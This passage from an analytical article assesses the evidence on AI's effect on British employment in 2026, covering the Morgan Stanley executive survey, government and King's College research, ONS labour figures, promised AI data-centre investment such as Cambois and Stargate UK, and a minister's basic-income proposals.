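Starmer acknowledged the risk to jobs most directly on 8 June. In *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026*, Starmer (2026) described a soap factory in Warrington that had closed after more than 130 years and was becoming a data centre. He said he had spoken to workers worried about their jobs, and he rejected two easy responses to AI: pretending that nothing was happening, and removing all the guardrails whatever happened to the communities left behind. "We can't know exactly where AI will cause disruption", he said, but the government could decide how to respond, and he pointed to apprenticeships, technical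 education and support for young people. He left office six weeks later. Unlike Kendall, he did not say in any of these speeches as prime minister that some jobs would go.

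## The evidence on AI and British jobs

Blackhurst claimed that the evidence was "all pointing one way". His main piece of research was the Morgan Stanley survey, in which British companies said that AI had caused a net loss of 8% of their jobs over the previous twelve months. Bloomberg reported the survey on 26 January 2026 in an article that Insurance Journal (2026) republished.

### Morgan Stanley's survey

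Morgan Stanley surveyed executives in Britain, the United States, Germany, Japan and Australia. Their companies had all used AI for at least a year and were in five industries where the bank expected AI to have a large effect soon: retailing of everyday goods, property, transport, healthcare equipment and services, and cars. The bank's summary, *AI’s Impact Accelerates* (5 February 2026), gives the number of executives as 935. It leaves Britain off its list of countries, but *AI at Work*, the bank's podcast about the same survey, includes it. If the bank divided its interviews evenly among the five countries, about 190 were in Britain.

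The executives estimated what share of jobs their company had cut because of AI, what share it had left unfilled when people departed, and how much it had hired because of AI. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI as a “license to reduce headcount”* gave the results by country:

| Country | Jobs cut or not refilled | New hires | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 23% | 15% | −8% |
| Japan | 24% | 17% | −7% |
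| Germany | 24% | 20% | −4% |
| Australia | 24% | 20% | −4% |
| United States | 17% | 19% | +2% |

British companies lost a slightly smaller share of jobs than companies in Japan, Germany and Australia, but had the worst net change in jobs because they hired so few people. American companies reported almost the same rise in productivity as British ones, about 11.5%, and ended up with more staff, so the technology alone can't explain the British result. A haulage company that can handle more deliveries with AI will hire drivers if it has more customers, but the British economy was growing slowly and payroll costs were rising.

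The 8% figure covers only jobs at the surveyed companies. As an illustration, if such companies employed a fifth of British workers and lost 8% of their jobs, with no change elsewhere, national employment would fall by 1.6%, or nearly half a million of Britain's roughly 30 million employees. Pound Sterling Live's *Bank of England Faces Mounting AI-induced Labour Shock* reported in the spring that the official count of employees on payrolls had fallen by only 74,000 over the year. Companies like those surveyed may therefore employ far fewer than a fifth of workers, other employers may have been hiring, or the executives may have overstated AI's effect.

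The executives surveyed could easily have overstated AI's effect on jobs without meaning to. They had to judge what would have happened without AI, which is difficult even for the person who made the decision. Someone who cut ten jobs after a tax rise and bought an AI system in the same month might sincerely give either as the reason. The survey also missed jobs that AI created or destroyed at other companies, such as a software supplier that expanded or a competitor that lost customers.

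Stephen Byrd, Morgan Stanley's head of thematic research, said the size of the loss "surprised us" but that the results "likely represent the worst-case scenario". The results varied widely by industry and company size. Across all the countries, car companies reported a net loss of 10% and property companies a gain of 1%. Companies with 501 to 1,000 employees lost 15%, while those with fewer than 49 gained 4%.

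The bank later repeated the survey in banking, software, computer hardware, semiconductors and professional services. British companies reported a net job loss of 6%, against an average of 5%, according to Pound Sterling Live. Germany went from a loss of 4% in the original industries to a gain of 1% in the new ones, so a country's result depends heavily on which industries the bank asks about. Britain did worse than average both times, which makes it less likely that the original result was a fluke. The second survey still relied on executives' estimates of AI's effects.

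### The government's assessment

Two days after Bloomberg's report, the government published an assessment by its new AI and the Future of Work Unit. The assessment found that hiring was falling faster in occupations more exposed to AI, but that "establishing whether AI is causing these patterns remains challenging".

The review first cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that about 70% of British workers were in occupations exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do or improve some of their tasks, compared with 60% in the United States. About half of those British workers had jobs in which AI seemed more likely to help than to replace them, for instance because society would want a person to remain responsible for the decisions. The rest, 32% of the workforce, had highly exposed jobs with less such protection. The review warned that researchers had barely tested these kinds of estimates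 against what later happened to the jobs.

The evidence on hiring came mostly from online job adverts. The consultancy McKinsey found that British adverts for occupations highly exposed to AI fell by 38% between 2022 and 2025, while adverts for the least exposed fell by 21%. Bloomberg found a smaller gap in its own analysis, published in its article about Morgan Stanley. Adverts fell by 37% for jobs that AI was likely to affect, such as software developers and consultants, and by 26% for the rest.

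Adverts for all kinds of jobs fell, so AI can't be responsible for the whole decline. If adverts for exposed jobs would otherwise have fallen as much as the rest, AI would account for at most 17 of McKinsey's 38 percentage points and 11 of Bloomberg's 37. Measuring from 2022 also makes the decline look worse, because employers were hiring unusually fast after the pandemic. According to FE News' *ONS Labour Market Data* (2026), total vacancies in January 2026 were about half a million below their 2022 level but only 85,000 below their pre-pandemic level.

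The review found that the number of people aged 16 to 24 working in computer programming fell by 44% in 2024, when employment in the digital sector fell for the first time in a decade. Programming is one of the tasks that AI does best, so we would expect to see an effect there early. But the review did not attribute the fall to AI, and it noted that hospitality, where exposure to AI is fairly low, accounted for 53% of British job losses between October 2024 and August 2025.

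The review also described two foreign studies that found no effect on employment. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, examined 33 months of American data and found that the mix of occupations was changing no faster than it had during earlier technological changes. In Denmark, economists examined records of workers and workplaces and found that AI had no measurable effect on earnings or hours, even for people who used it heavily every day. Workplaces that adopted AI did not start creating or cutting jobs at a different rate.

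The Danish study is better evidence than a comparison of job adverts in one important way, because it measured whether people used AI instead of relying on exposure, which measures only whether they could. But Danish employers may behave differently from British ones, and the study appeared in 2025, so it can't cover the more capable systems that employers have adopted since.

Blackhurst could also have cited a British sceptic, the consultancy Oxford Economics. ITPro reported in its article on the Morgan Stanley survey that the consultancy called the evidence that AI was disrupting work "patchy" and thought companies were blaming AI for ordinary restructuring. The evidence in January was mixed, although quite a lot of it pointed towards weaker hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI.

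### Research at King's College London

The most useful British study of that pattern is by Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London. He explained his method in a May interview, *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* (Singh, 2026). Other researchers had judged which tasks in each occupation AI could do in about half the time. The share of such tasks gave each occupation an exposure score. Klein Teeselink then scored each company by averaging its workers' scores.

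He compared the more exposed occupations and companies with the less exposed ones before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Suppose, for example, that adverts for paralegals and plumbers had risen and fallen together for years, but after ChatGPT's release they fell by 30% for paralegals and 20% for plumbers. The ten-point gap would be the estimated effect of AI. The comparison removes the effect of anything that affects both occupations equally, such as a general slowdown, but it assumes that they would otherwise have continued to move together.

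Klein Teeselink said the two groups had followed similar paths until ChatGPT appeared. Afterwards, hiring and salaries were lower in the more exposed companies and occupations, and the number of junior staff in particular fell. Nearly all of this happened in well-paid industries and occupations, and exposure made little difference in low-paid work.

In the government review, an increase of one standard deviation in an occupation's exposure to AI was associated with 3.9% fewer job adverts. That increase is roughly the difference between an average occupation and one more exposed than five out of six others. The gap became statistically significant about seven months after ChatGPT's release. The effect is modest, and much smaller than the raw gaps that McKinsey and Bloomberg reported.

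It also lasted only about 20 months before adverts returned to their original level, even though AI systems were improving and more companies were using them. If employers had been cutting back because AI was doing the work, we would expect the gap to have grown.

Klein Teeselink himself suggested another explanation, that companies might be hiring less because they are unsure whether they will need people in a few years, "not because they have already automated people away". He did not think his study settled the matter. A firm that delays hiring a trainee because of this uncertainty has reacted to AI, but AI has not displaced anyone, because no system is doing the trainee's work. The trainee still has no job, though the firm may start hiring again once it knows more about its future needs.

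A later study with Daniel Carey gives some support to the idea that uncertainty matters. They analysed hundreds of millions of job adverts in 39 countries and found that adverts fell by an average of 6.1% in occupations with many exposed tasks, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). The falls were larger in countries with stricter employment protection, where employers have more reason to wait before hiring people because they can't easily dismiss them.

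Klein Teeselink and Carey also found that it matters which tasks AI takes over, as well as how many. When AI takes over a human resources specialist's routine paperwork, the remaining work needs more expertise, so fewer people can do it and pay rises. Pay falls when AI takes over the difficult part of a job, as it can for some junior software engineers, because more people can do what remains. Pay could therefore rise in one occupation and fall in another with the same exposure score.

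All this research depends on how well the scores measure exposure. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) developed a separate index for British jobs, based on the tasks people do at work. A better index would make the comparisons more accurate, but it wouldn't show which employers had bought an AI system or what they had done with it.

Even a small loss of junior jobs could cause trouble later. Trainees traditionally learn by doing tedious work, and Klein Teeselink worried that companies would run short of experts if AI did that work instead. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, had given a similar warning in December 2025, according to Insurance Journal.

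### The official figures, January to November

British unemployment fell during 2026, according to monthly figures from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the official statistics agency. If AI had been destroying jobs on a large scale, we would expect unemployment to have risen.

| Measure | Published in January 2026 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 5.1% (September to November 2025) | 4.6% (July to September 2026) |
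| Employment rate, ages 16 to 64 | 75.1% (September to November 2025) | 75.4% (July to September 2026) |
| Unemployment rate, ages 16 to 24 | 15.9% (to November 2025) | below 16% (to August 2026), then lower |
| Vacancies | 734,000 | 690,000 (August to October 2026) |

EconoTimes' *UK Job Vacancies Fall to 690,000 as Small Firms Pull Back* (2026) gives the latest figures for unemployment and vacancies, and Vigar (2026), in *Labour Market Briefing*, gives the employment rate. For young people, CDI's *Labour Market Analysis to November 2025* gives the earlier figure and Pertemps' *Unemployment falls, inactivity rises, and vacancies drop even further* gives the later one.

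Vacancies, by contrast, have fallen to their lowest level since 2014, apart from the pandemic. Employers seem to be keeping most of their staff and hiring few new people, which is hard on those not yet in work. This pattern is consistent with AI displacing workers through vacancies left unfilled, which an unemployment rate can easily miss. It is also consistent with employers being short of money or worried about the economy.

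Unemployment and employment rates come from a household survey that has had problems for several years. EconoTimes' *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September* (2026) reported the ONS's caution that changes to the survey make short-term movements less certain. Payroll records were slightly weaker, with a provisional fall of 34,000 employees in October. The drop of half a percentage point in unemployment may therefore be partly noise, though it would be surprising if hundreds of thousands of people had just lost their jobs to AI.

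Young people had a worse year than the table suggests. Unemployment among 16 to 24 year olds was 16.4% in the figures published in July, and the number unemployed had risen by 112,000 in a year, according to CBI's *Labour Market Update July 2026* (2026). Unemployment in this group later fell. Lancaster University's *Beyond the youth unemployment headlines* attributed some of the earlier rise to more young people starting to look for work. From July to September, 959,000 young people were not in education, employment or training, according to EconoTimes' *UK Youth NEET Count Falls to 959,000 as Inactivity Nears Record* (2026). That was 17,000 more than a year earlier, but almost the same share of the age group.

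The monthly figures don't separate graduate jobs from others, so they can't confirm what parents were telling Blackhurst. The employment rate among people aged 22 to 24, most of whom have finished studying, is a rough substitute. It fell by 4.8 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, to 66.1%, according to *Recent fall in youth employment approaching decline seen during Covid*, an Institute for Fiscal Studies analysis of administrative records. Over the same period it fell by 7.3 points in a younger group starting at age 16, few of whom would be applying for graduate jobs. The parents were right that young adults were struggling to find work, but the larger fall in the younger group suggests that much of the problem has little to do with AI.

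### Other explanations for weak hiring

On 13 April Lord Londesborough, a peer with no party, asked Lloyd whether AI was becoming "a rather convenient punchbag for our rising unemployment". He blamed low growth, poor productivity and "increasing costs and taxes on jobs" instead. Lloyd began her reply with "Indeed", then discussed how much AI could raise productivity.

Employers mostly complained about costs. The government had raised employers' national insurance contributions and sharply increased the minimum wage. The CBI, the main employers' organisation, said in its *Labour Market Update January 2026* (2026) that "business cost pressures" were increasingly behind the cooling in the jobs market. The Learning and Work Institute's *Labour market briefing February 2026* (2026) attributed the cooling to low growth as well as rising employer costs.

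The industries that lost the most jobs fit this explanation. Payroll employment fell by just over 90,000 in the last quarter of 2025, and retail and hospitality accounted for 57,000 of that, according to figures in the Institute for Employment Studies' *Labour Market Statistics, January 2026* (2026). Helen Gray, chief economist at the Learning and Work Institute, said in Vigar's November briefing that the two industries had lost 140,000 jobs over the past year, which may include some of the 57,000. Both industries employ many people on or near the minimum wage. Retailers do use AI, and Morgan Stanley surveyed some of them, but robot waiters like the one Blackhurst met are still very rare.

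Vacancies fell mainly at smaller firms, which "continue to suggest that they may not be recruiting because of increased labour costs", according to the Office for National Statistics' *Labour market overview, UK* (2026) from October. Small firms are also the least likely to use AI. In the government review, 14% of businesses with five to nine employees used it, compared with 36% of those with at least 250. In Morgan Stanley's survey, small companies gained jobs from AI while larger ones lost them. If AI were driving the fall in vacancies, we would expect large firms to have led it.

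Higher staff costs are a less convincing explanation for Klein Teeselink's findings. A minimum wage mainly affects low-paid jobs, but he found the gap in well-paid ones. A tax that raises the cost of all staff should affect jobs similarly whether they are more or less exposed to AI, so comparing them should remove most of its effect.

Interest rates are harder to rule out. When borrowing becomes more expensive, technology, finance and professional services tend to cut back sharply, and many of the jobs most exposed to AI are in those industries. The Yale researchers thought higher rates might explain the fall in American hiring better than AI, since rates started rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. In Britain, the more and less exposed jobs followed similar trends until ChatGPT appeared, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But higher rates can take a year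 or more to affect hiring, so the timing isn't conclusive.

Researchers could better separate the effects of AI and interest rates by comparing workers at the same employer. If a bank stops hiring programmers but still hires security guards, the cost of borrowing is a less likely reason, because the bank faces the same interest rates whichever it hires. Researchers could also find out which companies have adopted AI and follow their staff over time, as the Danish economists did. The government review listed this kind of causal evidence among the things Britain still needed.

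In some cases, it may be impossible to separate the effects of taxes and AI. Justin Moy, who runs a mortgage firm in Chelmsford, told Bloomberg that the rising cost of staff was "driving a growing number of smaller businesses to use AI and outsourcing". Suppose that a small firm replaces its receptionist with an AI system only because a tax rise has made the receptionist too expensive. Both the tax rise and the AI system caused the loss, since the receptionist would still have a job if either had been absent. Lord Londesborough was right to object to blaming AI for everything, but evidence that taxes contribute to job losses does not rule out a role for AI.

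### What the evidence supported in January, and what it supports now

In January Blackhurst had good grounds for saying that some companies using AI had cut more jobs than they had created, and that employers were advertising fewer of the jobs most exposed to it. But he had no evidence that AI had reduced total employment in Britain, and Kendall had no better evidence for her prediction that AI would create more jobs than it removed.

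Research since then has strengthened the case that AI is affecting who gets hired, particularly for junior posts in well-paid occupations. Morgan Stanley found a net loss of British jobs in five more industries, and Klein Teeselink and Carey found falls in job adverts across many countries. But this research does not provide an estimate for the whole economy. In April, the Greater London Authority's economists combined exposure scores, job adverts and business surveys for the capital, where exposure is unusually high, and concluded in *London's workforce exposure to generative artificial intelligence* that the overall effect on employment "remains uncertain".

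A very large net loss of jobs now looks less likely than it did in January. The ONS described the labour market in October as "broadly flat in 2026", and the national totals have not shown the loss of jobs that "go immediately", which Stockwood feared. A smaller loss would be almost impossible to detect in those totals. A net loss of 100,000 jobs would be about 0.3% of payrolled employees, and the provisional figures moved by a third of that amount in October alone.

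The evidence is also always somewhat out of date. Most of these studies cover the years up to 2025, while the government review found that the length of tasks AI could complete on its own in fields such as coding was doubling about every seven months. Employers then need time to buy new systems and reorganise work around them. The studies are therefore good evidence that the AI companies were using in 2024 and 2025 had no large effect on British jobs, but much weaker evidence about the effect of 2026 systems.

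## What AI investment brings to Britain

Blackhurst claimed that the investment would add to job losses and that Britain would keep little of the gain. Both claims are hard to judge without knowing what the companies promised and how much of it they built.

### What the companies promised

Most of the investment came from the United States. In September 2025, during President Trump's state visit, the two governments agreed the Tech Prosperity Deal, a plan to work together on AI, quantum computing and nuclear power. Ministers also announced more than £31 billion of private investment, which the UK government's *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery* lists by company. The table also includes Amazon's commitment and two large data centre projects in the AI Growth Zones.

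| Investor | Announced | Sum | Jobs promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackstone (Cambois, Northumberland) | September 2024 | £10bn | about 4,000 |
| Amazon | before September 2025 | £8bn | no figure |
| Microsoft | September 2025 | £22bn | no figure |
| Google | September 2025 | £5bn | 8,250 a year |
| CoreWeave | September 2025 | £1.5bn | no figure |
| Salesforce | September 2025 | £1.4bn | no figure |
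| AI Pathfinder | September 2025 | over £1bn | no figure |
| BlackRock | September 2025 | £500m | no figure |
| Scale AI | September 2025 | £39m | four times its current staff |
| DataVita, with CoreWeave (Lanarkshire) | January 2026 | £8.2bn | 3,400 |

The September sums come to about £31.4 billion, of which Microsoft's £22 billion is 70%. Only half of Microsoft's money was for cloud computing and AI, according to The Daily Star's *US tech deals alongside Trump's UK visit* (2025). The government says the £22 billion includes "ongoing operations", and Microsoft already had 6,000 employees in Britain, so it might have spent some of the money anyway.

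Ministers promised "tens of thousands" of jobs from the whole package, but few of the companies gave a number. Google projected 8,250 jobs "at UK businesses", which presumably include its suppliers and customers.

Adding up the government's announcements would count some of the money twice. Blackstone's £10 billion made the news in 2024 and again a year later, when its site became part of the North East Growth Zone. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computing power, put £1.5 billion into the September package, and the same sum appeared in the Lanarkshire announcement four months later.

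The £100 billion that Kendall quoted in January for four Growth Zones probably comes from the UK government's statement in November 2025 that reforms to planning and energy could unlock "up to £100 billion of additional investment". If so, she presented the government's maximum as the amount the zones would bring.

### Amazon, Musk and China

Amazon committed £8 billion to building and running data centres across Britain. The government mentioned it in September 2025 as an existing commitment, separate from the £31 billion. Blackhurst could therefore have pointed out that Starmer's government was welcoming investment from a company that was cutting 30,000 office jobs. That would have been awkward for ministers, but it would not have shown that one caused the other, because Amazon could remove a layer of managers in Seattle without building a data centre in Britain.

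The government appears not to have backed any AI deal with Tesla or any other Musk company. Neither the September list nor the government's announcements about Lanarkshire include one.

Starmer's visit to China does not seem to have produced an AI investment either. Blackhurst described China as "one of the world centres for AI development" but named no AI deal from the visit. On 29 January, while Starmer was meeting President Xi, the UK government's AI investment news came from Airdrie, near Glasgow. Its *More than 3,400 jobs and targeted support for local communities* announced the Lanarkshire zone, which a Scottish company was developing with an American partner. Starmer was certainly seeking AI investment, but mainly from the United States.

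### One data centre in Northumberland

Cambois, a village on the Northumberland coast, has a large empty site where a coal-fired power station used to stand. Britishvolt planned to make car batteries there but went bust. Blackstone, an American investment firm, then bought the land for its data centre company, QTS. It plans ten buildings with a total capacity of 720 megawatts, according to the trade news site DatacenterDynamics.

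The government said the £10bn AI data centre would create about 4,000 jobs, according to the BBC's *£10bn investment in AI data centre confirmed*. Blackstone expects 1,200 construction jobs and 400 permanent ones at the site. Northumberland County Council estimates up to 2,700 more "indirect/induced" jobs, meaning jobs at suppliers and at businesses where workers spend their wages. The total is up to 4,300, so the government's figure probably included all three kinds.

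The investment per permanent job at the site is simple to work out:

£10 billion ÷ 400 jobs = £25 million per job

If all 2,700 indirect jobs appeared and lasted, the investment per job would fall to about £3.2 million. Data centres are expensive to build and need few people to run them, so a high figure is normal. According to the developer's own numbers, about 800 of the 3,400 jobs in Lanarkshire are for permanent data centre staff and AI specialists such as researchers and coders, and the rest are in construction. That is roughly £10 million for each of the 800.

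At these two rates, the £28.2 billion the government expected for all five zones would bring between 1,100 and 2,800 lasting jobs at the sites. This is a rough estimate from only two projects, but it suggests that most of the 15,000 jobs ministers advertised would be temporary or at other businesses. *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?*, a September 2026 review by Dods Political Intelligence, reports that when asked for a breakdown, the government said it made no specific assumptions about what the indirect jobs would be or where.

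None of this makes Cambois a bad deal. £25 million per job would be far too much for taxpayers to spend, but Blackstone is paying. Taxpayers do contribute something, since developers in the North East zone can get cheaper energy, but the village gets 400 jobs on a derelict site. One councillor recalled that 2,000 people left the area to find work after the coal mine closed in 1968. The parish council of nearby Choppington was less enthusiastic and feared the effect on local employment would be limited.

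### What the companies had built by December 2026

Two of the best-known projects from September 2025 had gone badly. One was Stargate UK, a plan by OpenAI, Nvidia and the British company Nscale to install up to 8,000 AI chips in north-east England by early 2026, and eventually 31,000. OpenAI paused it on 9 April, saying in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) that it would go ahead once "regulation and the cost of energy" made long-term investment possible.

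Industrial electricity in Britain costs roughly four times as much as in the United States, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026). OpenAI was also cutting its spending plans before a stock market listing, so British prices may not have been the only obstacle to its UK project. Nobody had applied for planning permission at the main site, Cobalt Park near Newcastle. The Guardian reported in July that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before the project was announced.

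Nscale also planned to build Britain's largest AI supercomputer at Loughton in Essex, with 23,040 Nvidia chips that Microsoft would rent. A Guardian reporter who went there in March 2026 found a working scaffolding yard. Microsoft pulled out in October and confirmed it on the 19th, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026). Wheatley (2026) explained in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* that grid officials had told Nscale they could not supply enough power until the 2030s. Nscale said it was still committed to Loughton and was looking for other sources of power.

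The Next Web reported that DSIT admitted it was "not playing an active role in auditing" companies' investment commitments. A government press release had described a £1.9 billion investment contract with Nscale that nobody had signed. The £14 billion figure for private investment in the January 2025 Action Plan came from the companies themselves.

Other projects were moving:

- **Waltham Cross, Hertfordshire:** Google announced the opening of a data centre in September 2025, as part of its £5 billion.
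- **Lanarkshire:** DataVita secured £300 million of finance in August 2026 to expand one data centre and build another. It said that work was well advanced and that the first facility would be complete by the end of the year, according to the UK government's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment*.
- **Newport, South Wales:** Microsoft is building a £400 million data centre, with completion due in January 2027, according to Pounds, in *AI Growth Zones UK and their Data Centres*. Nebius, another company that rents out AI computing, has agreed to install its systems at a separate site in the city.
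- **Cambois:** Earthworks began in October 2025, as Holland (2025), in *Council's green light to £10bn data centre*, reported. Two months later councillors approved the first two of the ten buildings, according to the BBC's *First phase of data centre works given go-ahead*.
- **BT sites:** Nscale, BT and Nvidia are going ahead with up to 14 megawatts of AI computing at three existing BT sites. Cambois would have about fifty times as much.

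The publicly owned National Wealth Fund guaranteed £202 million of the lending for the Lanarkshire project, so taxpayers could lose money if it fails.

Progress in Culham, the first Growth Zone, has been much slower. South Oxfordshire granted one relevant planning permission in 2025, down from five in 2024 and eight in 2023, according to Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests*. North Tyneside, which includes Cobalt Park, granted ten, up from four, but many of those schemes were in the planning system before the area became part of a zone. The zones had not yet produced the rush of building that ministers described, but a year or so of planning data is too little to call the policy a failure.

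Power is the main obstacle. *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026) cites figures from the energy regulator showing that about 315 data centre projects are waiting for grid connections totalling 73 gigawatts, while only about 2 gigawatts of data centres are connected. Many of those projects will presumably never go ahead.

The shortage explains the appeal of a plan announced in November 2026 for a data centre campus at Drax in North Yorkshire (Stan, 2026, *Drax plans a £20B AI data centre at Britain’s largest power station*). The site already has a 4 gigawatt grid connection. The headline figure was more than £20 billion, but the first phase would cost £2.5 billion and still needed approvals and a tenant (Sean, 2026, *Brookfield plans £20bn AI data centre at Drax power station*). Days later, the growth minister said that data centres would continue as "essential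 infrastructure" (Chen, 2026, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*).

### Would fewer data centres mean fewer job losses?

The failure of Stargate UK is a useful test of Blackhurst's first claim. A British company that was using ChatGPT to answer customers' emails in March 2026 could keep doing so after OpenAI paused the project in April. If the company had planned to replace six customer service staff, the pause gave it no reason to change that plan.

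If a minister had refused permission for Cambois, Britain would have lost 400 jobs in Northumberland without making insurance claims handlers' jobs in Norwich any safer. Their employer could still send its claims to an AI system running in Portugal, where Nscale invested €695 million to supply chips for a Microsoft data centre while its British projects stalled. Most employers could buy AI from abroad in the same way.

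There are exceptions. A hospital or defence contractor that must keep its data in Britain, or prefers to, might use AI only if a local data centre is available. Some investments also include help with adopting AI. Oracle, for example, reaffirmed a $5 billion commitment that includes expanding the AI infrastructure it provides to the British government. A scheme run by Nvidia and techUK offers companies and researchers training and funding for AI and robotics.

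Ministers claimed that investment would speed up AI adoption, saying in September 2025 that Nscale's projects would give British businesses "the cutting-edge chips they need to adopt AI, innovate and compete". If they are right, the deals would bring forward some job losses along with the productivity gains. Ministers who count the extra adoption towards growth should also count its effect on jobs.

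The effect is probably small so far, because most of the new chips are not in place yet and companies take time to change how they work. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, thought the productivity gains might take five or ten years to arrive. "There's no shortcutting the time for diffusion", he told the BBC, as TechInformed reported, adding that organisations would have to change their processes. Neither he nor the government estimated how much faster British employers would adopt AI because of the deals.

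Bargaining power is a better argument for Blackhurst's side. A government that has announced £22 billion from one company has a reason not to annoy it. The security think tank RUSI warned in *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?* that courting American technology companies could weaken Britain's power to regulate them and make the country more dependent on them. OpenAI's statement in April shows how such pressure could work. The company named regulation as one of its conditions for returning, when Britain had not settled how copyright law would apply to AI.

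The same pressure could affect tax. The windfall levy Stockwood once suggested would fall on some of the companies whose data centres he was employed to attract, and they could threaten to build elsewhere. There is no direct evidence that Starmer's ministers softened a tax or a rule to win one of these investments. But there is a real risk that AI investment, while it may do little to increase job losses, will make it harder for the government to raise the money to help people who lose their jobs.

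### Who owns the gains

Britain keeps part of the money from a foreign-owned data centre. Builders and technicians earn wages there and pay income tax on them. The owner pays business rates, which are a tax on commercial property. Councils in England's Growth Zones can keep all of the growth in that revenue for 25 years, according to Dods Political Intelligence. In Lanarkshire the developer has promised a community fund of up to £543 million over 15 years, or about £36 million a year, for things such as training, coding clubs and food banks. The Treasury can tax any profit the owner makes in Britain, and the rest belongs to the shareholders, who in Blackstone's case are mostly abroad.

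Britain gains less from buying AI software. When a law firm in Leeds pays for an American AI system, the supplier may need only a small sales office in London, or no office at all. Much of the profit may come from research and computing in the United States, so Britain would have a weak claim to tax it.

Blackhurst exaggerated when he wrote that Britain was "nowhere" in AI technology of its own. Lloyd told the House of Lords in April that the British AI sector employs 86,000 people. The government also says the sector is the largest in Europe and raised £6 billion in 2025, 80% more than the year before. The jobs are well paid, and a researcher in London pays British income tax whoever owns the laboratory. But 86,000 is only about 0.3% of British employees, and the figure counts jobs in Britain regardless of who owns the companies.

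He had a stronger case on ownership, because Britain is much better at starting AI companies than at keeping them British-owned. In September 2025 Kendall named Arm, Wayve and Google DeepMind as "British success stories". Google owns DeepMind, and the Japanese company SoftBank owns most of Arm, which designs chips. SoftBank also owns Graphcore, which Kendall used as an example in her January speech. Of the four, only Wayve, which makes software for self-driving cars, was still an independent British company.

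The government's main answer was the Sovereign AI fund, which has £500 million to help British start-ups grow. It has backed companies including Ineffable Intelligence, the chip company Olix, and Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery business spun out of DeepMind and controlled by Google's parent company, Alphabet. A separate £1.1 billion AI hardware plan supports British chip companies. Both are sensible responses to Blackhurst's complaint, although public money for "sovereign" AI can also help foreign shareholders, as in Isomorphic's case.

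The Sovereign AI fund is tiny by American standards. In *Prepare or decline*, an article published in November after she left office, Kendall (2026) wrote that venture capitalists had invested $194 billion in American AI companies the previous year, more than six times the total for Britain and the European Union combined. At that rate, the fund is worth little more than one day of American investment. Kendall wanted a much larger fund, and a target for public services to buy more British technology, because start-ups struggled to win government contracts. She also complained that AI, which she had been in charge of until July, had not yet been a top priority for the government.

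Britain can gain from technology it doesn't own. Suppose an American AI system saves a British manufacturer £1 million a year and costs £100,000. The manufacturer keeps £900,000, which it can use to cut prices, raise wages or increase profits. If the supplier could raise its price to £900,000, nearly all of the gain would go to the United States. The price depends largely on competition, so foreign ownership would matter far more if British employers relied on one or two AI companies and could not easily switch.

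## Basic income for workers displaced by AI

Even if Britain keeps much of the gain from AI, workers who lose their jobs to it may never see the money. Stockwood wanted the country to accept AI investment, expected some industries to lose jobs quickly, and thought the state should support and retrain the people who lost them. He never published a plan, but his reasoning is fairly easy to infer from his remarks.

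### Sharing the gains

The OECD paper's lowest estimate is an extra 0.4 percentage points of productivity growth a year. The British economy produces roughly £3 trillion a year, so this would be worth about £12 billion in the first year. The Treasury collects somewhat over a third of national income in tax, so it would receive a little over £4 billion. Paying £100 a week for a year to 500,000 people who had lost their jobs would cost £2.6 billion. The country could compensate them, still have a net gain, and have more to share the following year. If it rejected the technology, it might lose many of the same jobs anyway and would have no gain to share.

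This works only if the gains are large enough and arrive in time. Daron Acemoglu's estimate of 0.1 points a year implies about £1 billion in extra tax in the first year, less than half the cost of the payments. The job losses could also come well before most of the gains.

The argument also assumes that most displaced people find other work. If they don't, companies may produce the same amount with fewer staff, which would raise productivity but hardly change national income. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, warned that if AI removes jobs faster than new ones appear, tax revenue will fall just as welfare costs rise, according to International Business Times UK's *Darren Jones Warns AI Job Shock Could 'Crack' UK Economy* (2026). In a lecture published as *A modern Britain*, Jones (2026) described Labour's economic thinking for almost 70 years as a bargain to grow the economy, tax the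 proceeds fairly and spend them on public services. Stockwood's position is a version of that bargain and has the same weakness, because both rely on growth to produce tax revenue.

He also had a political reason to care about the people who lose out. After his defeat in Lincolnshire, Stockwood (2025) wrote in the New Statesman essay *Labour's broken faith* about voters who felt that others were making decisions about the places they called home. He thought a policy could be "technically defensible" and still "feel like cruelty". An average gain in national income would not have impressed many of the people he met on their doorsteps.

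### The taxes Stockwood stopped mentioning

Before he became a minister, Stockwood had suggested the windfall levy as a possible source of the money. He had also warned that AI could make "a really small cohort of super-wealthy elites even wealthier" because they controlled the capital and the technology, Rogelberg reported.

His New Statesman essay took a different approach. As a candidate for mayor, he had promised a Lincolnshire First Fund, which would raise £1 billion from pension funds and private investors and return at least part of the dividends to the community. He called this "Not redistribution, but reinvestment". A windfall levy is redistribution because it takes profits from their owners after they have made them, whereas the fund would have given local people a share from the start. Both respond to his worry about ownership, which a UBI funded by ordinary income tax would not.

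Stockwood had also called for wealth taxes, but he stepped back from that after joining the government, according to HRreview's *Universal basic income discussed as AI raises job-loss fears*. Two months before Stockwood's appointment, Jonathan Reynolds, then the business secretary, dismissed the idea, saying "We're not going to do anything daft like that", City AM's *Jonathan Reynolds slams wealth tax as ‘daft’ in broadside against Labour left* reported. In a City AM interview that October, Stockwood said he was "trying to stay away from the politics".

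In January the Financial Times mentioned the levy only as something he had suggested previously. In office he kept talking about the payment but apparently stopped talking about the taxes that might fund it, which left his proposal without a source of money. This doesn't prove he had changed his mind, because British ministers must support government policy in public, whatever they think of it.

### People who lose jobs, or everyone?

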